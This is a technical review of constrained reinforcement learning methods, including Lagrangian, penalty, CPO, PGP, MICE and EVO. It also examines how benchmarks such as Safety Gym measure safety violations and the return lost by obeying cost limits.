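Δ is the current excess, I is the running sum of past excesses, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round. In the cart example, keeping $K_I$ = 0.05 and adding $K_P$ = 0.025 changes the sequence of steps outside to 35, 40, 27.5, 18.8, 20.6, 25.9, 27.7, 25.9 and 24.1. The swings now die out, although the policy still exceeds its budget several times on the way. This stability requires tuning more coefficients.

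Oscillation also occurs on realistic tasks. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO-Lagrangian, a common primal-dual learner, on simulated robots and found large oscillations and frequent breaches of the safety limits.

### Penalties on cost and on excess cost

The simplest penalty method maximises $J_R - wJ_C$ for a fixed weight w. This objective doesn't include the budget, so the learner can meet the budget only if someone finds a suitable weight. In the cart example, no weight works. When w is below 1, the cart leaves its range as much as it can. When w is above 1, it never leaves, and when w equals 1, every policy scores the same.

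A squared penalty keeps the budget and charges only for the excess:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \beta\,[J_C(\theta) - V]_+^2.$$

The gradient of the penalty is $2\beta[J_C - V]_+\nabla J_C$, so the effective weight on cost is 2β times the current excess. Because this weight depends only on the current excess, it can't keep rising after the policy has started to improve.

The marginal penalty falls to zero at the limit, so the policy settles slightly over it, at the point where the penalty for one more time step outside equals the reward gained. In the cart example the excess is 1/(2β), which is 10 time steps for β = 0.05 and 1 for β = 0.5. A larger β therefore gives a smaller breach, but it also requires a smaller step size. With β = 0.5 and the old step size of 20, a policy 10 time steps over the limit would face a marginal penalty of 10, and the next update would push toward a cut of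 180 time steps outside. The step size would have to be below 2 for the run to settle, and a cautious policy would then need many more rounds to reach the limit.

Penalising the excess without squaring it removes this remaining violation if β is larger than the constraint's optimal Lagrange multiplier. The objective then has a sharp corner at the limit, so a learner with a fixed step size tends to jump back and forth across it.

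### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) chooses each update so that the new policy should still be within budget. It approximates return and cost by straight lines around the current weights and solves a small problem for the change in weights Δ:

$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to}\quad (J_C - V) + g_C^\top \Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

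The vectors g and $g_C$ are the gradients of return and cost. The last condition defines the *trust region*. It keeps the KL divergence between the old and new policies' actions below about δ, because the straight lines are accurate only for small changes. The solution is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{1}{\mu} H^{-1}(g - \nu g_C),$$

with μ and ν chosen to satisfy the two conditions. CPO thus also has a price on cost, but it computes a new one for each update.

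Suppose a policy has two weights, the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2, and the policy's cost is 0.05 below the limit. Raising either weight increases the return equally, but raising the first also increases the cost one for one. Without a limit, the best step would raise each weight by 0.141, which would put the cost over the limit. CPO instead raises the first weight by 0.05 and the second by 0.194.

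If the policy is already over budget, the version that both papers by Gao and colleagues use ignores the return and takes the longest permitted step that lowers cost:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_C^\top H^{-1} g_C}}\; H^{-1} g_C.$$

In the example this moves the first weight by −0.2 and leaves the second alone.

CPO fails near a boundary when the cost curves upwards or the estimate of its gradient is poor. The update then crosses the limit although the straight-line forecast stayed inside. The theory allows for this, but only with a loose bound:

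$$J_C(\theta_{\text{new}}) \le V + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity ϵ is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one. Both papers by Gao and colleagues use δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the last term 1,400ϵ. Even an ϵ of 0.1 would allow the cost to exceed a budget of 25 by 140. Actual overshoots are far smaller, but the bound is so loose that it gives little assurance that a machine will stay close to its budget.

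### Safety layers

A safety layer sits between the policy and the motor. If the policy proposes action a in state s, the layer finds the closest action that satisfies a safety condition. When the condition is linear, $h(s) + k(s)^\top a' \le 0$, the answer is

$$a' = a - \Big[\frac{h(s) + k(s)^\top a}{k(s)^\top k(s)}\Big]_+ k(s).$$

This method leaves safe actions unchanged and adjusts unsafe ones just enough to meet the condition. Unlike the other methods, it can prevent breaches from the first step of training. Ramirez and colleagues recommend similarly direct ways of enforcing limits, such as specially built output layers, when the problem has enough structure.

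How well the layer prevents violations depends on the condition it checks. Suppose it checks whether the cart's position will be within 2.0 after the next hundredth of a second. A cart moving outwards at 2 metres per second passes this check until it is 2 centimetres from the limit. If the motor can slow it by at most 10 m/s², the cart needs 20 centimetres to stop, so the layer reacts too late.

A layer that limits the stopping point, $x + v^2/20 \le 2.0$, would start braking at 1.8 and stop in time, but this requires knowing or learning how strongly the motor brakes. The goal-reaching experiment with a separate safety policy had a similar weakness, since all its mistakes happened after that policy took control.

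### Policy Gradient Penalty step by step

Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP), the method that Wolf and colleagues propose for constrained exploration, uses the squared penalty. It looks for the weights that minimise

$$P(\theta) = -\mathcal{H}(\lambda^{\pi_\theta}) + \beta\,\big[\mathcal{R}(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})\big]_+^2,$$

where $\lambda^{\pi_\theta}$ is the policy's occupancy measure, $\mathcal{H}$ its entropy and $\mathcal{R}$ the constraint function, which already has the budget subtracted. Each training round has five steps.

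1. Run the current policy for a batch of B episodes of H steps each.
2. Estimate the occupancy of each state-action pair from its discounted visits in the batch:
$$\hat\lambda(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\big(s_t^{(b)}=s,\ a_t^{(b)}=a\big).$$
3. Give every state-action pair a *pseudo-reward*, which measures how much a little more time there would improve the penalised objective.
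4. Treat the pseudo-rewards as ordinary rewards and estimate the policy gradient from the same batch.
5. Move the weights along that gradient and, if they leave the permitted set, return them to its nearest point.

The method returns the policy from the last round. For entropy and an ordinary cost c, the pseudo-reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = -\log\hat\lambda(s,a) - 1 - 2\beta\,\big[\mathcal{R}(\hat\lambda)\big]_+\,c(s,a).$$

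For other constraints, the derivative of $\mathcal{R}$ replaces c. With entropy, a state has no fixed reward, so PGP recomputes rewards each round from the latest occupancy estimate.

Suppose a policy spends 97 per cent of its time on one state-action pair and 1 per cent on each of three others. Without a constraint, the common pair has a pseudo-reward of −0.97 and each rare pair has one of 3.61, so the gradient pushes the policy towards the rare pairs. Now suppose one rare pair has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.5 per cent and β = 100. The excess is 0.005, so the penalty on that pair's pseudo-reward is 1, which lowers it to 2.61. If the policy's share of time there rose to 2 per cent, the penalty would be 3 and the pseudo-reward would be −0.09.

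Using a single batch for every estimate biases the gradient of the penalty. This gradient is the product of the size of the excess and the direction that reduces it. Both depend on the unknown occupancy, so estimating them from the same episodes makes their errors correlated. Earlier methods for general problems collected separate samples, used extra running averages or assumed that the constraint was known exactly. Wolf and colleagues prove that in their setting the bias stays small enough if the batch is large and the episodes are long.

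### What the guarantee requires

Neural networks usually make such problems non-convex, so a learner can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. But this problem is convex in terms of occupancy, because any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, and entropy and the permitted constraints have no misleading local optima over these mixtures. The proof extends this *hidden convexity* to the policy's weights.

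That step assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the policy is a smooth softmax, a formula that turns scores for the actions into probabilities. It also assumes that small changes in occupancy correspond to small changes in the weights, that the policy can always move a little towards the best occupancy, and that the objective and constraint are smooth. Entropy isn't quite smooth near zero occupancy, so the full proof adds a small constant inside the logarithm.

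Wolf and colleagues verify that a policy meets the required conditions if it stores a separate score for each state and action, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state. Their grid-world test starts from one fixed tile, so this result doesn't directly cover it.

The last assumption is *strong duality*, which means that for some finite penalty weight on cost, the constrained and penalized problems have the same best value. It is weaker than the common *Slater condition*, which requires a policy that satisfies the limit by some margin. For an ordinary cost budget, strong duality holds if any policy satisfies the limit.

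Under these assumptions, the last policy's entropy is within ε of the best achievable in expectation, and its expected excess satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[[\mathcal{R}(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})]_+\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The bracket is now inside the average, so an outcome below the limit can't offset a breach. The average is still taken over the randomness of training, so one run can do worse than ε if others do better.

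The guarantee requires about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ training rounds of about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes each, or about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of episodes by 64. The penalty weight must also grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as the leftover breach in the cart example suggests.

The stated bound also grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Dividing each of SafeCartpole's four state variables into 20 intervals and the push into 10 would give 1.6 million pairs. The theory doesn't cover the continuous version, so the results on SafeCartpole and PointMass are evidence of how the method works in practice, not examples of the theorem.

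### The grid-world test

Wolf and colleagues tested the method on a finite problem, FrozenLake, a grid with four holes in the middle. The agent should visit tiles and take actions as evenly as possible while avoiding the holes, and an episode ends if it reaches the bottom-right corner. Each step in a hole has a cost of 50, any other step has a cost of −0.001, and the average discounted cost must not exceed zero. The small negative cost allows the agent to spend about 0.002 per cent of its discounted time in holes.

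The comparison between PGP and the primal-dual method of Ying and colleagues used ten random seeds for each. The table covers the policies from the last 1,000 rounds of every run, or 10,000 policies per method.

| Share of late policies | PGP | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Violation at most 0.1 | 97.21% | 65.33% |
| Violation at most 0.01 | 92.43% | 51.01% |

A violation of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.022 per cent of discounted time in holes, which is eleven times the limit but still very little. The primal-dual runs kept crossing the limit, and a share of 51 per cent is about what one would expect from a learner that moves evenly above and below it. PGP's entropy was only slightly below that of an agent with no limit, while the primal-dual agent explored less fully.

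Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. Wolf and colleagues tried seven values for each of the baseline's two learning rates, seven for its momentum setting, and three batch sizes. But the baseline had no PID-style damping, so the test doesn't show that PGP would beat a primal-dual method designed not to oscillate.

The penalty weight mattered less than one might fear:

| Penalty weight β | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
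|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds until convergence | 2,200 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

If the weight is too small, the constraint violation is larger. Once the weight is large enough, increasing it further barely changes the final entropy or constraint value, but training takes longer. A weight 20,000 times as large took about four and a half times as many rounds, a much smaller slowdown than the theory allows. Batches of eight episodes were enough, although the theory calls for far larger ones.

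A suitable weight still depends on the units of cost. When Wolf and colleagues lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed larger weights to get similar results, and tested weights about 25 times as large.

### Constraints or penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that engineers should not turn a non-negotiable requirement into a penalty with a fixed weight. They give a small example in which no weight works, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best permitted point is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + w sin x instead gives x = π/2 for any weight w below 1, where sin x is twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, the worst permitted point because cos x is largest there. A primal-dual method with damping found the right answer at every limit they tested, but the undamped version doesn't converge on this problem.

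Ramirez and colleagues also object to the amount of tuning that penalties require. In one example, half of a network's weights had to be zero, and finding a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. They tried the same 20 values as penalty weights and as step sizes for updating the multiplier in the primal-dual method. None of the penalty weights hit the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. At the target, the primal-dual classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the penalised classifier that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable penalty weight between 1 and 2.15.

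Their third objection is that penalty weights weaken accountability. A budget is a public claim that others can check, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

These objections are convincing against a fixed weight on cost, but PGP penalises only the excess over a stated budget, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such methods. Their paper's original title recommended constraints "over penalties", and a revision narrowed this to "fixed penalties". In their own example, a squared penalty has its best point at sin x ≈ 0.53 with β = 10 and at about 0.503 with β = 100. A larger β brings the best point as close to the limit as one likes, whereas a fixed weight on sin x never brings it near. A learner that starts very close to π/2 can still get stuck there, though Wolf and colleagues' assumptions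 rule out this kind of trap.

Part of the criticism does apply to PGP. Its final policy can slightly exceed the cost limit, by an amount that depends on a weight someone has to choose. If the limit must never be exceeded, the engineer should train with a lower one. Ramirez and colleagues admit that primal-dual methods can oscillate or diverge, that noisy cost estimates keep the multiplier from settling, and that the remedies need tuning too. Their experiments also use classifiers and a textbook function rather than agents whose actions determine what data they collect.

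When exploration has to end with one usable policy, the evidence so far favours the squared penalty over an undamped primal-dual method. Comparing the squared penalty with a damped primal-dual method would test the two positions better, but neither paper does this.

### When the learner underestimates cost

All these updates rely on an estimate of future cost, usually from a second neural network called the *cost critic*. Gao, Ding and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that this estimate tends to be too low. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, the algorithm shifts it towards actions with low estimated cost, which favours actions whose cost has been underestimated.

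Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9. The critic learns from its own estimates of later states, so the error can build up. If the same error occurred at every step with γ = 0.99, the total would approach 99.

To check whether this happens in practice, Gao and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. Both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method underestimated cost throughout training on several tasks.

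Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores unsafe states that the previous policy visited. It then adds an artificial cost to new states that resemble them:

$$c^{I}(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{d_i^2 + 0.001}},$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_{10}$ are the distances to the ten most similar stored states. Before rescaling, a state identical to all ten gets 3.16, and one at a distance of 0.1 from each gets 0.95. MICE adjusts the weight on this artificial cost, raising it when the critic's estimates are too low and reducing it when they are too high.

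The main tests covered four navigation tasks and four in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. Each method ran with six random seeds and 10 million training steps, with a cost budget of 25. On the running tasks, MICE's average cost stayed within budget throughout training. On the navigation tasks, it exceeded the budget much less than the other methods, with similar or better returns. The error of MICE's critic came close to zero.

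A further test suggests that caution alone doesn't explain the benefit. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more breaches than 3 did. Using the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the error but didn't remove it.

The proof that MICE converges again assumes a finite problem, this time with a table of values instead of a network. It also multiplies the weight on the artificial cost by a factor that shrinks towards zero over the updates. The added protection therefore fades during training, even if the network's errors remain.

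### When a few episodes are very costly

Even an accurate estimate of the average gives little information about the worst episodes. The second paper from the Shanghai group introduces Extreme Value policy Optimization (EVO), which adds a safety margin based on the most costly episodes. Both papers appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

EVO takes the episodes whose cost is above average and fits a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which they exceed it. Extreme value theory predicts this shape for values above a sufficiently high threshold. If q is the share of these costly episodes that may still exceed the budget, the margin is

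$$m = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\big(q^{-\xi} - 1\big),$$

where σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ how slowly large ones become rare. The learner then requires $J_C + m \le V$.

Suppose σ = 5, ξ = 0.2, 20 per cent of episodes cost more than the average, and one in ten of those may exceed the budget. The margin is then 14.6, so with a budget of 25 the average cost must be at most 10.4. About 2 per cent of all episodes would cost more than 25. EVO also learns more often from episodes with unusually high costs or rewards, and reuses data from earlier policies to get enough of them.

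Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight tasks of the same two kinds, again with six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. On the navigation tasks, its average cost started above the limit, quickly fell within it and stayed there. They also scored each method by dividing its average return during training by the share of episodes that broke the limit, plus a small constant. The five methods' scores on each task add up to about 1, so an equal share would be 0.2.

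| Task | EVO | CPO | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reach goals | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.212 |
| Point, reach goals | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.192 |
| Point, circle | 0.236 | 0.186 | 0.211 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.250 | 0.132 | 0.245 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.213 | 0.159 | 0.214 |

EVO had the highest score on seven of the eight tasks. It had a clear lead when robots had to reach goals among hazards, but the lead almost disappeared on the running tasks, where methods that track the remaining budget did about as well. Because the score combines return with breaches of the limit, it doesn't show how often any method broke the limit. EVO took about 12 hours to train, roughly 30 minutes longer than CPO, and fitting the distribution took less than ten seconds of that.

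The experiments are better evidence for EVO than its theoretical guarantee. The paper describes EVO as having zero constraint violation, but the theorem concerns the expected cost, and individual episodes may still exceed the budget. The theorem also requires the margin to be as large as CPO's worst-case overshoot. With the paper's settings and a full-sized update, that overshoot is again 1,400ϵ, so the margin would use up the whole budget of 25 unless ϵ were below 0.018.

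EVO and MICE both learn from past breaches of the limits. Gao, Ding and colleagues suggest filling MICE's memory from existing data for uses such as driving, where collecting unsafe states is too expensive. This would work only if the data contained enough breaches.

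## What obeying the limits costs in task performance

An agent that respects a limit usually earns less reward than one that ignores it. Researchers measure the loss by training some agents with the limit and others on reward alone, then comparing return and constraint cost separately. The difference in return includes both the reward that no agent could earn within the limit and the reward lost because the learning algorithm didn't find the best policy within it. Most published results don't separate the two.

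### Strong agents with no reason to obey

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, to swing up the pole and to make the walker, the quadruped and the humanoid walk. D4PG's policy always picks the same action in a given state, while DMPO's is partly random. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes per task with five random seeds. The reward did not depend on whether the agent obeyed the limits.

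Agents breached the limits more often as `safety_coeff` was lowered from 1 towards 0, which makes the limits stricter. The agents had no incentive to respond to the limits, so the increase came mainly from counting more of the same behaviour as unsafe. A return of about 860 on the swing-up can therefore go with few breaches or many, depending on how strict the designer makes the limits.

In the swing-up task, breaches clustered while the cart moved back and forth to raise the pole, so the share of unsafe steps depends on how long the episode lasts. If a policy breaks a limit on 60 of the first 200 steps and then balances the pole without another breach, the share is 6 per cent in an episode of 1,000 steps but 30 per cent in one of 200. A machine that restarts often would therefore break its limits at a much higher rate than the benchmark figure.

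### Mixing safety into the reward

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues then gave the agents a reason to obey by changing the reward to

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\,r_c,$$

where $r_b$ is the ordinary task reward, $r_c$ is the number of limits the agent satisfies at that step, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. They fixed `safety_coeff` at 0.5 and varied α. As α rose, the agents soon began to take the limits into account, but too high a value quickly ruined their performance on the task.

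The arithmetic of the cart-pole helps to explain this. It has three limits, and a cart at rest under a hanging pole satisfies all of them, so doing nothing earns 3α per step. Now take a policy that earns an average task reward of 0.86 per step and breaks b limits per step on average. It earns $(1-\alpha)\,0.86 + \alpha(3-b)$, which beats doing nothing only if

$$\alpha < \frac{0.86}{0.86 + b}.$$

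If the policy breaks one limit on every tenth step (b = 0.1), swinging up is worthwhile until α reaches about 0.90. If it breaks one on every second step, the threshold is 0.63. An agent that could only choose whether or not to swing up would abandon the task abruptly at the threshold. Real agents can also swing up more gently, which should make the change more gradual.

The same α also has different effects on different bodies. The cart-pole has three limits, the walker and quadruped four each, and the humanoid five, so $r_c$ can reach 5 on the humanoid while the task reward stays at or below 1. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the mixture naive and recommend reporting each part of the reward separately. A single total would not show whether an agent earned its reward by walking or by standing still.

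### Safety Gym and its rule for comparing agents

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym, which has three robots. Point can turn and move forwards or backwards on a plane. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a series of places. It should keep out of hazards, which are circles on the ground, and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

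Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. That gives 18 environments with constraints and nine without. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, whatever the cause. In the published experiments, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit on average cost was 25 per episode.

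Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the budget below every agent that keeps to it. When two agents keep to the budget after equal training, one is better if it does at least as well as the other on both return and cost rate over training, and strictly better on at least one of them. An agent with a return of 20 and a cost rate of 0.02 is therefore neither better nor worse than one with a return of 15 and a cost rate of 0.01.

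Under this rule, an agent cannot make up for exceeding its budget with a high return, as it can under the penalised return that Mankowitz and colleagues use. However, the rule also ranks a robot that never moves above one that reaches every goal at an average cost of 26. Ray and colleagues allow for noise around the budget, which makes the cutoff slightly less strict, but a robot that never moves still counts as a valid result.

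The 2019 results, averaged over the 18 constrained environments with three seeds each, were:

| Learner | Return | Cost above budget | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty for constraint violations during training, removed nearly all of unconstrained PPO's constraint violation but kept only a quarter to a third of its return. CPO kept more than three quarters of PPO's return, but so much of the violation remained that CPO ranks below both under the ranking rule.

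The loss also depended heavily on the robot. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 57 per cent of PPO's with Point, 37 per cent with Car and 5 per cent with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian's return with Doggo was essentially zero. The unconstrained learners did well with Doggo, so they could control its legs. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained learners struggled to learn to walk safely. More obstacles also increased the loss. TRPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 51 per cent of PPO's on level 1 to 15 per cent on level 2.

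These results are now mostly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned readers not to take the scores as the best each algorithm could achieve.

### Results since 2019

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software. They added an ant and a racing car to the navigation tasks, and new tasks in which walking or swimming robots earn reward for moving fast but should stay below a speed limit. The table shows some of their results. The first number in each cell is the return relative to unconstrained PPO. The second is the cost as a multiple of the budget, so a second number above 1 means the agent exceeded the budget.

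| Task | PPO, no limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1.00 / 38.33 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.15 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1.00 / 22.00 | 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.59 / 0.71 |
| Point, reach goals | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.72 / 0.91 |
| Racing car, reach goals | 1.00 / 4.26 | 1.18 / 2.58 | 0.26 / 0.51 | 1.19 / 0.77 |
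| Doggo, reach goals | 1.00 / 2.28 | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.69 |
| Car, press buttons | 1.00 / 16.09 | 0.08 / 1.75 | 0.01 / 0.47 | −0.04 / 1.08 |

The unconstrained ant incurs a cost of about 958 in a 1,000-step episode, or almost one point per step, against a budget of 25. Over the six speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut the average cost by 98 per cent and the return by 45 per cent. In Ji and colleagues' results, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the budget, one of the exceptions to their statement that every constrained method kept within the budget on these tasks.

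The learners differ much more on the navigation tasks, where layouts change at random. Some keep most of the return and others almost none, and their ranking changes from one robot to the next.

*SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on a learning method for hard limits, uses the same tasks and explains how to read their returns. In the goal tasks, a robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and loses it for moving away. A return near zero therefore means the robot made little progress, and a negative return means it tended to move the wrong way.

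On the task where Point reaches goals, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for two learners after 3 million steps. AS-SAC earned a return of 18.1 at an average cost of 23.3, within the limit of 25, while VT-MPO earned 17.7 at a cost of 30.3. On the task where Car presses buttons, AS-SAC's return was −1.6 at a cost of 4.0, and VT-MPO's was 0.8 at a cost of 58.8. Seven years after Safety Gym appeared, learners can do well within the limit on one of its easier tasks and still fail on a harder one.

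*CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark with eight environments at three levels of difficulty, also uses a cost threshold of 25. Unconstrained PPO was safe in 25 per cent of the environments on level 1, 12 per cent on level 2 and none on level 3. PPO-Lagrangian was the only learner that met every cost bound on levels 2 and 3. In one environment on level 1 and another on level 2, unconstrained PPO had the highest return of any safe agent even though it ignores the limit, so obeying the limit there need not have reduced return.

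Some recent papers emphasise gains in safety more than any loss in task performance. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from industrial control to stabilise the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight given to constraint costs. The paper reports reductions of up to 74 per cent in the number of violations, 89 per cent in their size and 67 per cent in average costs. A robot that never moved could achieve similar reductions, so readers also need the returns to judge the method.

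*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports both reward and safety cost for agents that must infer the limits from an expert's behaviour. On the task where the Point agent reaches goals, two established methods cut the safety cost by 91 per cent but kept only 14 and 20 per cent of the baseline's reward.

### Three reasons for a lower return

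When the limit rules out the best behaviour, a constrained agent unavoidably earns less. It can also earn less because it is too cautious to collect rewards the limit allows, or because it explored too little to find a good safe policy, but these losses are avoidable.

Let $J^*(V)$ be the highest return that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most V, and $J^*(\infty)$ the highest return with no limit. If a learned policy has return $J_R$ and cost $J_C \le V$, its total loss splits into

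$$J^*(\infty) - J_R = \underbrace{J^*(\infty) - J^*(V)}_{\text{the limit}} + \underbrace{J^*(V) - J^*(J_C)}_{\text{unspent budget}} + \underbrace{J^*(J_C) - J_R}_{\text{poor use of what it spent}}.$$

None of the three terms can be negative. Suppose a robot can reach a goal in 40 steps by crossing a hazard, which adds 10 to its safety cost, or in 50 steps by going around it. In 1,000 steps, it can reach 25 goals if it always crosses and 20 if it never does. A cost budget of 25 allows 2.5 crossings on average, which raises the best safe result from 20 goals to 20.5.

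Suppose a trained robot reaches 12 goals and incurs no safety cost. It falls 13 goals short of the best unconstrained result. The limit accounts for 4.5 of these and the unspent budget for 0.5. The robot misses the other 8 because it doesn't find or follow the safe route efficiently. Comparing it only with an unconstrained robot would wrongly attribute all 13 to safety.

The last term can also include excessive caution. A robot that makes an unnecessarily wide detour and one that passes just outside the hazard both have zero cost. To distinguish excessive caution from poor exploration, an experiment has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

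### Comparing with the best feasible policy

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, one can compute the best feasible policy exactly. The unknowns are the occupancies λ(s, a), and the problem is

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)V,$$

with one further condition for every state s′, which ensures that some policy can produce these occupancies:

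$$\sum_{a}\lambda(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\lambda(s,a).$$

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, P gives the probabilities of moving between states, and V is the limit on the discounted cost. The objective and constraints are linear in λ, so a standard solver finds the optimum. Dividing the optimal value by 1 − γ gives the best discounted return, and solving the problem for several budgets shows how much return must be lost under each.

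The usual navigation tasks are continuous and too large for an exact comparison of performance with and without the limits, but researchers can simplify them. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) turns the task in which Car reaches goals into a finite problem with a fixed layout, where each decision starts a longer movement. Such a model allows an exact comparison, but because the layout is fixed, the agent does not have to cope with new arrangements of hazards. The computed loss in performance would therefore apply only to the simplified task.

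That paper compares its own method, which optimises the average task cost, with two others that optimise discounted objectives. Comparing each method's learned policy with the best feasible policy for its own objective would show how much of any performance gap comes from learning and how much from the choice of objective.

### What comparisons between learners can show

Even when nobody can compute the best feasible policy, we know its return is at least the highest that any learner achieves within the budget. On the hopper with a speed limit, CPO kept 73 per cent of PPO's return within the budget, while PPO-Lagrangian kept 58 per cent, so at least 15 percentage points of PPO-Lagrangian's loss were avoidable. On the task where Doggo must reach goals, CPO kept 30 per cent while using half the budget, and PPO-Lagrangian kept 5 per cent while using none of it.

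On the ant task with a speed limit, seven of the eight constrained learners that Ji and colleagues tested stayed within the budget and kept between 51 and 55 per cent of the return. These similar results suggest that the limit itself caused most of the loss, as one would expect when a robot earns reward for speed and has to slow down. They don't prove it, because the learners have a lot in common and could share a weakness.

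Ji and colleagues compared three versions of CPO on the humanoid with a speed limit. All three stayed within the budget, but they kept 71, 36 and 5 per cent of PPO's return. The limit was the same for all three, so most of the loss in the weakest version came from its implementation or settings.

Unconstrained agents can also fall short of the best possible return. With the racing car, TRPO-Lagrangian got a 19 per cent higher return than unconstrained PPO while staying within the limit. A limit can't raise the best possible return, so PPO must have missed a better policy. Dividing a safe agent's return by PPO's may therefore understate how much return is lost by obeying the limit.

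Longer training helps to identify poor exploration. Both learners in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* improved substantially on the Point task when trained for 3 million steps under the same cost budget, so their earlier shortfall was at least partly a failure to learn. On the Car task, VT-MPO's return stayed near zero even though its cost was more than twice the budget. Staying within the budget therefore can't explain the low return, although VT-MPO's attempts to reduce cost may still have disrupted its learning.

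Gao and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of caution when they gave MICE a constant extra cost, which lowered its returns. The task and the budget stayed the same, and only the learner's pessimism changed.

A similar experiment could explain Doggo's poor results by first training the robot to walk on level 0, where nothing is unsafe, and then adding the hazards and the budget. If it then did much better than a robot that had to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time, the main problem would be learning to walk under a penalty. If it stopped walking once the hazards appeared, excessive caution would be the more likely cause.

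### Average budgets and regular harm

A budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode allows a robot to enter a hazard in every episode. If the hazard represented a person's foot, no return would justify that. This objection is strong wherever a single breach does serious harm, and it applies to most of the results above.

The usual test for *offline* learners, which train on a fixed set of recorded data, has the same weakness. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a stricter limit of 10 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and tests each trained policy on 20 episodes. A policy counts as safe if its average cost is within the limit, even if one episode had a very high cost. The paper states that its results concern average cost per episode and don't show that a policy respects the limit in every state.

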